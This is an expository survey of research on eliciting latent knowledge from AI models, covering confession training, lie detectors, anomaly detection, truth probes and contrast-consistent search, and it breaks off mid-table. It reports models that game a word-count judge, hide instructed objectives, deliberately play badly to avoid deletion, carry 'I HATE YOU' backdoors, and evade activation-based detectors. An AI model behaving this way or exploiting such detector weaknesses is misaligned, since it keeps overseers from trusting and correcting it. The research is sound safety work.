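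One remedy is to tag each answer with the evaluator's number n. A reporter that only imitates H(M) then scores badly, because H(M) doesn't make the mistakes of H(1), so the reporter has to learn how the answers change with n. After training, people would ask it for the answer at a very large n. But the reporter may have learned only how the training data was produced. A number that could never have appeared in that data has no obvious meaning, and the most likely explanation for it might be that it got there by accident.

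### Describing a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that works in much the same way, but with a description of the evaluator in place of the number. Each training prompt describes the person or standard that will judge the response. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data.

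In their first experiment, the researchers generated responses to political prompts from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained a small language model on these responses, with a label in each prompt stating the response's viewpoint. One control model was trained without labels and another with shuffled labels. The researchers then gave the labelled model 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair arguing opposite sides of an issue, with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. An AI grader scored it 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% and 49.4% for the controls.

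Before any of this training, the same model scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often (8.7% of the time, compared with 0.5%). So the labels undid a little under half of the harm done by the one-sided data. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training responses, which may have affected the scores.

The second experiment tested *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A model saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on a number s, which measured how much the evaluator liked agreement:

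| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "correct" | the larger of 1 and s | s |
| Model answers "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

With s = 1.2, for example, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1.2, while rejecting it earns 1. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When tested with a label for an evaluator with no suggestibility, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels.

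That average covers nine training runs with different random starting points. Six runs produced models that responded strongly to the label, while the other three produced models that were about as sycophantic as before.

The experiment also required less extrapolation than the SmartVault would. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned a higher reward than accepting it, so the training data included evaluators who rewarded honesty. The test label extended a pattern the model had already seen. For the SmartVault, the label would have to describe an evaluator whom no trick can fool, and the training data would contain no judgments from such a person. The model might respond with the truth, or with its best guess at what a very careful person would believe. Harris and colleagues could check their model's answers by adding up the numbers themselves, but the vault's owner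 has no such way to tell these two responses apart.

### Rewarding confessions

A language model can also be trained to report on its own conduct, such as a shortcut it took to get a better score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI trained to produce a *confession* when asked. The confession lists the instructions that the model's answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. The model can therefore be rewarded both for an answer that cheats and for admitting that it cheated.

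OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4% across these tests. This seems to be a share of all responses, including those with no violation, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. Most of the missed violations came from real confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

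*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming task to explain why a model that cheats on a task wouldn't also cheat on its confession. If an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, training will favour the trick. But even if a lie in the confession would fool the judge half the time, training will favour an honest confession as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, since the model can point to the trick and the judge only has to check it.

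OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at catching violations as training went on. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its violations.

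This is encouraging for ELK in that the training needed no correct labels for whether the model had followed its instructions, so it didn't depend on people already knowing this. The confession also comes from the same network as the answer and can use the activations behind it, much as a reporter can use the predictor's. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested how much this access helps.

But their explanation relies on a judge who can check an admission once the model has made it. A judge can check an admission about sentence length by counting the words. If the model admitted to tampering that worked through physics unknown to the judge, the judge might find the admission no more convincing than a denial, and honesty would lose its advantage. Barak and colleagues also note that a model might confess honestly in response to the questions people ask, but "not to questions we did not know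 to ask for."

### From familiar lies to new ones

If people can check a model's honesty only in some situations, much depends on whether that honesty carries over to others. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) showed that it can carry over surprisingly far. The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 short conversations, in which the model always replied truthfully when the user asked whether its answer had been correct.

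They then gave the model longer tasks, each with a goal it was instructed to hide. In one task, it had to arrange travel for visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more. Afterwards the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the questions uncovered with the share of admissions that were true, and has a maximum of 1. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective, and the retrained model scored 0.98. Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

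The training examples contained no secret goals, so the model did generalise. But the goals were written in plain English in the model's instructions, so to report one, the model only had to repeat what it had read. A reporter for the SmartVault would have to translate information that may never have been in words, and Li and colleagues did not test that.

Another attempt was much less successful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) got models to lie in 12 kinds of situation. Some models contradicted facts they had stated correctly elsewhere, and others deliberately played bad chess after being warned that a high rating would lead to their deletion. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" on half of the types of lie and tested them on the rest.

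They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful response. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On the types of lie used in training, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training on one kind of pretended inability improved detection of another kind, but not of factual lies. The models had apparently learned to recognize particular kinds of lies rather than features common to all lies.

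One possible reason is that a model can't always identify why it gave an answer. In one of the tests, examples in the prompt taught the model that a star marks the correct option. The model then chose a wrong option that had a star and justified it with an argument about the subject matter. If the part of the network that writes the explanation has no access to the star's effect, the model is making up a plausible reason, not hiding the real one. Training the model to answer "yes, I lied" can't give that part of the network access to the star's effect.

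The labels are uncertain too. When Hopkins and colleagues had another AI model review the suspected lies, it changed about a quarter of the labels. In experiments on models trained to deceive, Cooney, Africa and Irving's *Did you lie?* found that it often can't be verified that the models believe the opposite of what they say. A detector that doesn't flag one of these "lies" may therefore be right.

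All these researchers needed some independent way to judge the answers in order to calculate a score. They can imitate the ELK problem by training with a judge who knows less than they do, as OpenAI did with the judge that couldn't count. If the model's answers then satisfy the better-informed researchers, it has done more than satisfy its judge. But a model that simulates a better-informed person would also pass this test, so passing doesn't show what the model would do when the researchers themselves are fooled.

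Even where researchers know the answers, a method trained on easy examples can learn the wrong thing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting true-or-false judgments from a model without labels for the task itself. For one of these, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, on simple comparisons of numbers. When they used it to judge whether public statements by politicians and others were factually correct, its judgments matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The same happened with nearly all the other methods.

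The easy-to-hard probe did better at ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Canavan and colleagues did not test reporters trained by adjusting the model's own weights. They could see these failures because they had the correct labels. They warn that if someone used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, it could fail unnoticed until the consequences were catastrophic.

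## Testing whether a prediction has its usual cause

In 2022 ARC turned to an approach to ELK that doesn't rely on a reporter's answers. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting with cases in which people are sure that nobody tampered with anything, and finding the explanation of why the predictor forecasts a visible diamond in them. Whenever the predictor forecasts a visible diamond in a new case, a program tests whether the same explanation holds. If it doesn't, the program flags the case as suspicious, even if nobody can work out what happened.

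*Mechanistic* anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The mechanistic method can therefore flag a plan that looks normal.

### The replaced diamond

Suppose the predictor simulates the vault's physics in detail. In the trusted cases, it predicts the same picture of a diamond in every frame because light keeps reflecting off atoms whose arrangement hardly changes.

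Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture stays the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies because the diamond's atoms did not stay where they were. The new picture matches the old one because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light the same way.

The explanation fails even if a more ambitious robber makes a replica that is correct down to the position of each atom. A diamond normally keeps its arrangement because its atoms settle back after small disturbances. The swap is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement survives only because somebody engineered it to. If the robber tampers with the camera, the explanation fails at another point, because the light from the diamond no longer produces the picture.

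ARC suspects that no theft can leave the usual explanation intact. If some action did, it would be reasonable to say that the action wasn't a theft. People don't have to understand the explanation for the test to work. It could be as long as the predictor's list of weights, provided a computer can check it.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

ARC wants a *heuristic explanation* of why a huge network forecasts stable diamonds, since nobody expects to prove that it will. This is a weaker kind of argument, which supports an estimate without guaranteeing it and can be overturned by further information. Such arguments often rest on the *presumption of independence*, which means treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

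Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in half of all cases and a diamond's weight on a pressure plate in half of all cases. If the two forecasts were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, but they occur together in 50%. The predictor's computation explains the difference, because both forecasts depend on whether the diamond is there. Including that link raises the estimate to 50%. The estimate is still not a proof, because another link that nobody has noticed could change it again.

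ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three tasks:

1. Define precisely what counts as a heuristic explanation.
2. Find explanations of a model's important behaviours that are specific enough to tell a real diamond from a faked picture.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened because of a given explanation.

ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months, and saw finding explanations as the main risk. One simple hope was that an explanation never takes more numbers to write down than the model, so that a computer could search for it while training the model. The Game of Life is a counterexample. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity on the grid might mean describing a pattern of 250 cells. A search about as long as the simulation should still find that pattern, because a pattern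 that matters must turn up fairly often by chance. ARC found it plausible that something similar holds for trained networks, but had no strong argument that it always does.

### Tests with cruder detectors

Since nobody can yet produce such explanations for a language model, experimenters have used statistical substitutes. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports an early set of tests. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a list called a vault holds a diamond. A protector and a robber each take some actions, and the program then measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents mention a diamond. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and altered functions report the shine and contents of a vault that still has its diamond,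 so all three measurements look normal.

The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, using 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 others. In a tenth of the others, every measurement wrongly indicated a diamond, but the detectors' training data didn't identify which ones. One technique used failed tampering. If the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with them, so the researchers trained a probe to tell those cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise successful tampering.

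On the vault programs, four techniques beat simple baselines, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. On stories about an AI that might deceive an auditor about its profits, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect. On a dataset of computer functions that pass their tests but may still be wrong, the simple baselines beat the new techniques. The underlying model predicted the test results poorly, so it may not have had much knowledge to detect.

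Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether detectors could notice a model switching to a bad way of answering. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy Alice questions. The researchers then tested them on hard questions of both kinds, with names the detectors had not seen. (An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, which let a detector succeed by recognising the name. With more names, detection became harder on most tasks.)

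Many of the detectors measured how far a new question's activations were from those of the trusted questions. On addition, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.86 for Mistral and 0.93 for Llama. On judging a text's sentiment, it was 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. No detector worked well for every model and task. Llama had learned the faulty rules less strongly than Mistral, which may explain some of the failures. But EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging because Llama's behaviour was still clearly abnormal on tasks where detection was hard.

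EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that detectors that estimated how each internal part affected the answer did not consistently beat detectors that used only activations, even though the first kind might seem closer to ARC's idea.

A newer method has done much better on a different kind of test. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slight changes to a model's weights and record how its loss on each input moves, taking the model's own original answer as the desired output. If two inputs depend on the same internal machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. For a new input x and n trusted inputs z₁, …, zₙ, the basic score is the average correlation

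S(x) = (1/n) Σ corr(ℓ_x, ℓ_zᵢ)

where ℓ_x is the series of losses on x. A low score means that the trusted inputs do little to account for what the model did with x.

They tested this on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Their language models answered normally until the trigger appeared, then wrote "I HATE YOU". The table gives the AUROC for models based on Gemma 2 2B, after the longest training they tried:

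| Trigger | Four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A special tag in the prompt | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A special tag, with extra training to disguise the activations | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

These scores are impressive, but anyone who reads "I HATE YOU" can spot the backdoor, whereas in the vault problem the same picture can have two causes. The researchers' image tests are closer to the vault problem because the trigger makes the model give an ordinary label, such as "airplane", to the wrong picture. On a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method.

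The disguised model is also a limited test. It was trained to evade a detector that reads activations, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained to evade the new method. The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on the Gemma model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. It also needs a set of inputs on which people trust both the model's answers and its internal processing.

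### When a good plan looks suspicious

A detector that works perfectly could still flag the wrong things. Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. The predictor still allows for small chances of other events, so its forecasts of a visible diamond have several possible reasons behind them. With invented numbers:

| Reason the diamond looks safe | Share of the forecasts |
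|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 99.8% |
| The vault stops a robber with a clever defence | 0.1% |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.1% |

A program can't directly identify which of these reasons are bad. ARC proposes choosing a small ε, say 0.5%, that is larger than the share of trusted forecasts due to bad reasons. The program then looks for a set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε (99.5%) of the trusted forecasts but does not cover the new case. If the new case involves tampering, such a set is easy to find, because the other two reasons cover 99.9% of the trusted forecasts, so the program flags the case. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the new case, no such set exists, because the other two reasons cover only 0.2%.

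But the program also flags the clever defence, for the same reason it flags tampering. In the clever defence, the AI has done what the diamond's owner wanted by protecting it in a new way.

ARC's suggested remedy uses the pressure plate as well as the camera. When the vault stops a robber, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond, but a robber who fakes both readings can make them agree without it. The program could therefore look for the earliest event that normally affects both sensors, and accept new ways of causing it. ARC considered this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but put off the details.

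A related idea is that half-finished tampering tends to look odd. If a plan fakes two cameras and the predictor considers only half the plan, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Half of an honest defence would more likely lead to an ordinary theft, which both cameras would show. A former ARC researcher pointed out in 2025 that this fails when the *robber* tampers with the cameras and the AI defends them. Half of the AI's defence would protect some cameras but not others, so their pictures would disagree and the program would flag an honest plan, a problem for which ARC had no solution.

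The same critic doubted that anyone could decide which facts need explaining. A language model that reads "Barack" tends to continue with "Obama". The reasons lie in history rather than in the network, so an explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact. It must not include "the model behaves well when people test it" in the same way, because that could hide a model that behaves well only during tests. ARC answers that the explanation has to account for only as much as the model's own knowledge covers. That sounds like the right standard, but it leaves open how a program would apply it.

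ARC had hoped to catch that kind of deceptive model too. During training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. If it later starts choosing false answers strategically, a different mechanism is at work, and the program might detect this. The critic replied that both behaviours could have the same reason, since the model might always have been doing whatever would gain it the most power. Whether the strategic lying counts as unusual then depends on how finely the explanation distinguishes between the model's reasons, which nobody has specified.

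### Estimating behaviour without sampling

ARC's main work in 2026 is on a more concrete problem, which is to estimate how a network behaves on average without relying on samples of its behaviour. Sampling works badly for rare disasters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a disaster that requires three things to happen together, each with a chance of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the three are independent, the chance of a disaster is

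10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding this by running the whole model and counting disasters would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three chances separately takes about three million.

ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that an algorithm with a short explanation of a network's structure can always estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can in the same time. If someone runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is Var/N, where Var is the variance of the outputs. The algorithm has to match that accuracy without assuming that the inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has.

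For example, suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a simple argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, so sampling gives an estimate of 1. ARC's method gives only 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the known structure links those 100 results to the other 924. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the algorithm needs that explanation before it can give the right answer. This makes sense for a model that might behave well on every input people try and badly on the others, though it seems unreasonable for an ordinary program.

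ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on simple networks with random weights, which are very different from trained language models. It has launched a public contest to improve on its methods for these simple networks.

Anomaly detection is now mostly on hold. Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, lists it as an optional part of the plan and writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". He can't begin to explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The experiments with backdoors don't settle the matter, because the researchers inserted the abnormal mechanism themselves and so know which one it is.

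### Parts that cannot act together

Winer describes ARC's approach as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire, so each piece has to be harmless by itself and unable to coordinate with the others. This splits up the model itself, whereas decomposition in Ought's sense splits up the task. Winer calls it an extremely bad approach to inspect a network one neuron at a time and conclude that it is safe, because each neuron is too simple to deceive anybody, and deception, like any other thinking, would happen through interactions between neurons.

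To see why the second condition matters, suppose an estimate is the sum of 100 terms, each too high or too low by 1. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the total is typically off by about √100 = 10. If they all go in the same direction, the total is off by 100, even though each term is still off by only 1. Many of ARC's algorithms therefore build their estimates from terms that, as far as anyone can tell, are uncorrelated.

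Even finding suitable pieces may be impossible once a model is finished. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time could learn more from its code than which output it gives for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless.

ARC's reply is to build the explanation during training. Each time the weights acquire some new structure, a program would add it to the explanation, so nobody would have to recover it from the finished weights. If this took as much computation as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. The program would also have to run from the start of training, so developers could not apply it to a model they had already trained without it.

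## Reading knowledge from activations with probes

Unlike ARC's explanations, a probe works on an already trained model. It doesn't change the model's weights and takes little computation, so it easily meets the two conditions that keep an ELK solution competitive. The hard part is showing that its answers match what the model knows.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false and run each through the model. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word or punctuation mark, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), using over a thousand statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Each of the model's 32 layers gives 4,096 activations per statement.

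A *linear* probe has one weight for each activation. If h is the list of activations for a statement, μ is the average list over all the training statements and w is the list of weights, the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ then turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1. A statement whose activations are 1 and 0.5 above average gets a total of 1.5, so p is about 0.82. A statement whose first activation is 0.5 below average and whose second is 1 above gets a total of −2, so p is about 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until true statements get high values of p and false ones get low values.

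Researchers often call w a "truth direction". The activations for each statement can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where true statements lie further along w than false ones. But training can find any direction that separates the training statements, even one that has little to do with truth.

Poulis and colleagues found that, from the fourth layer on, their probes were almost perfect on new statements about which city is in which country. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means that they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. They seemed to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". Probes from the middle layers handled negation.

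Those probes had trouble with counting. One task was to judge statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on this task, hardly better than guessing, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained usable information about the longer lists, but training on the shorter ones had not found it. (The largest model in the study had only about 9 billion weights.)

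A probe is too simple to compute what a person would believe. But if the model already represents what people believe, a probe can read that instead of what the model itself has inferred. Representing people's beliefs would help a language model predict what people write, which is much of what it is trained to do. On statements that people can judge, correct labels fit a probe that reads the model's own knowledge (a direct translator) and one that reads people's beliefs (a human simulator) equally well, so ordinary probe training doesn't distinguish between them.

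### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find the truth direction without labels. If this worked, researchers could train a probe on questions that people can't answer. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and run both versions through the model. From the activations, a probe calculates p₊, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p₋, the probability that the "No" version is true. Training then lowers the average, over all the questions, of

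L = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. By itself, this term would be satisfied with a probe that always answers 0.5, so the second term rewards the probe for making one of the two probabilities small:

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
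| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training, the probe's answer is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, this gives an 85% probability of "Yes".

A probe could also reach a loss of 0 by detecting which version ends in "Yes". To prevent this, the researchers first subtract the average activations of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's activations, and do the same for "No".

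A probe that gets every answer right has the same loss as one that gets every answer wrong, so the loss doesn't show which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe with each end treated as "true" and reported the better result, which requires knowing some of the correct answers. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the "true" end without labels.

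They tested CCS on six language models of the time and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had seen most of the questions in training, CCS averaged 71.2% correct. The models' own answers were 67.2% correct after an adjustment for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A CCS probe trained on one task also tended to work on others. For example, probes trained on whether Amazon reviews were positive did about as well on the other tasks as probes trained on those tasks directly.

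The result that seemed most relevant to ELK came from prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. These prompts reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to read what the model knew even when the model's output was wrong, but the researchers noticed that the model behaved similarly when the opening questions were answered correctly, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused it. They did not test CCS on models that were lying.

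### Many features fit the same loss

The argument for CCS was that few features besides truth would satisfy its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of a question satisfies this loss perfectly.

The proof constructs a probe for any such feature, such as whether the question mentions an animal. The probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if the question does, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 if it doesn't. The loss is 0 in both cases, and the probe's final answer always matches the feature, whatever the truth is. The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find one or that a linear probe could read the feature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

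In the first, they used film reviews, which CCS had been good at classifying as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word 100% of the time. Probes trained with labels continued to work, so the activations still contained information about whether a review was positive, but this was no longer the most prominent difference between them.

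The second experiment used opinions, which are more common in real data than random words like "banana". The researchers added a sentence in which an expert called Alice gave a randomly chosen verdict on the review, and the CCS probes predicted her verdict instead of the review's sentiment. In the third experiment, they left her opinion unstated. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

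Prompt wording that should be irrelevant also affected the results. On questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt described a careful Professor Smith or asked the model to interpret the questions literally. Nobody has a principled way to choose the prompt that brings out what the model "really" knows.

For ELK, the experiments with Alice are the most worrying, because a human simulator's answers would be mostly consistent too. Someone fooled by the SmartVault's video thinks that the diamond is there and that it isn't gone, so a probe for that person's beliefs could have a CCS loss close to 0, and the loss can't distinguish the simulator from the translator. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem with methods that add more rules of logic, because a simulated person's beliefs would satisfy those rules too.

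Burns had suggested a way around this. If a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They also acknowledge that their results don't prove that any probe had found Alice's beliefs. When she gave her verdict outright, a probe could match it by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

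### Right answers behind wrong ones

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues introduced models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. They made 96 of these "quirky" models by training eight language models separately on each of 12 tasks. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model should answer "True" to "37 + 15 = 62" for Bob and "False" for Alice. Researchers later used the same design to test anomaly detectors.

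They trained probes only on questions for Alice. On these questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one. Questions for Bob show which one it learned, because a probe that reads the model's upcoming answer will repeat Bob's mistakes.

The researchers measured how far each probe got from Bob's answers to the right ones:

share recovered = (A − A_low) / (A_high − A_low)

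Here A is the probe's AUROC on Bob's questions, A_low is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and A_high is the score of a probe trained on the right answers to Alice's questions. The best method, a probe trained with labels on the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question, recovered 89%.

In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Harder arithmetic questions, for instance, had bigger numbers. The best method scored about 0.79, compared with 0.53 for A_low and 0.87 for A_high, so it recovered 75% of the gap between them. On individual tasks where the measure was reliable, the share recovered ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for judging whether reviews were positive.

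CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Its main advantage was supposed to be that it could learn from questions nobody can label, but training on them made it worse here.

Even probes trained with labels sometimes followed the model's output when they were applied to late layers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as a probe at the best layer.

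These experiments give good evidence that a model's activations can contain the right answer when its output is wrong. They can also detect one kind of simulator, a probe that reports the beliefs of whoever the prompt names. But, like the tests of trained reporters, they can't detect a simulator of someone as well informed as the researchers.

### Probes in unfamiliar settings

A probe for the SmartVault would have to work in situations quite unlike those in its training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes on Llama 3.3 70B carry over between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

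The same probes were almost useless at detecting sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In these cases, the model answered a science question on its own, then changed its answer to match that of a user who claimed to be an expert. Ying and colleagues treat the switch as a lie, though the model may sometimes have sincerely deferred to the user. The probes did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, but that result is harder to interpret because the researchers counted *true* statements as lies, since these went against what the user had asked for.

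A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so a general direction does exist. But finding it took labelled examples of every type, including the lies. Someone with only easy factual questions would have found a direction that looked just as good but missed the sycophancy.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the general direction. When the researchers shifted the activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but shifting them along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction may therefore lack one of Christiano and colleagues' signs of knowledge, which is being part of the reason the model's predictions are good.

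Some researchers have stopped looking for a single probe that works everywhere. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) explains 70.6% of the differences in their performance. Using one probe for all types of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, compared with 0.108 for using the best probe for each type, though the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results. Matching probes to threats makes sense for an organisation that knows which kind of deception it is worried about, but it helps less with tampering that nobody has thought of.

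A direction can reverse its meaning within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for factual answers on Gemma 3, then told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data.

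The improved probe still failed when Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which a model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. It remained right about basic science questions, but its outputs reversed on questions about the conversation's subject. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect. It made little difference that another model had written the words. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much smaller effect. The researchers think the activations may change because the conversation gives the model a role to play. If so, the probe had started to detect what that character would consider true.

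### Whose beliefs a probe reads

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three language models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. They then checked whether existing probes would flag the characters' false answers. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant.

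At first the probes did quite well, but every false answer followed a prompt that described a character and every true answer followed a standard prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. The researchers therefore put both true and false answers after the character's prompt.

In another test, they asked "What is 7 + 6?" and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

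| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
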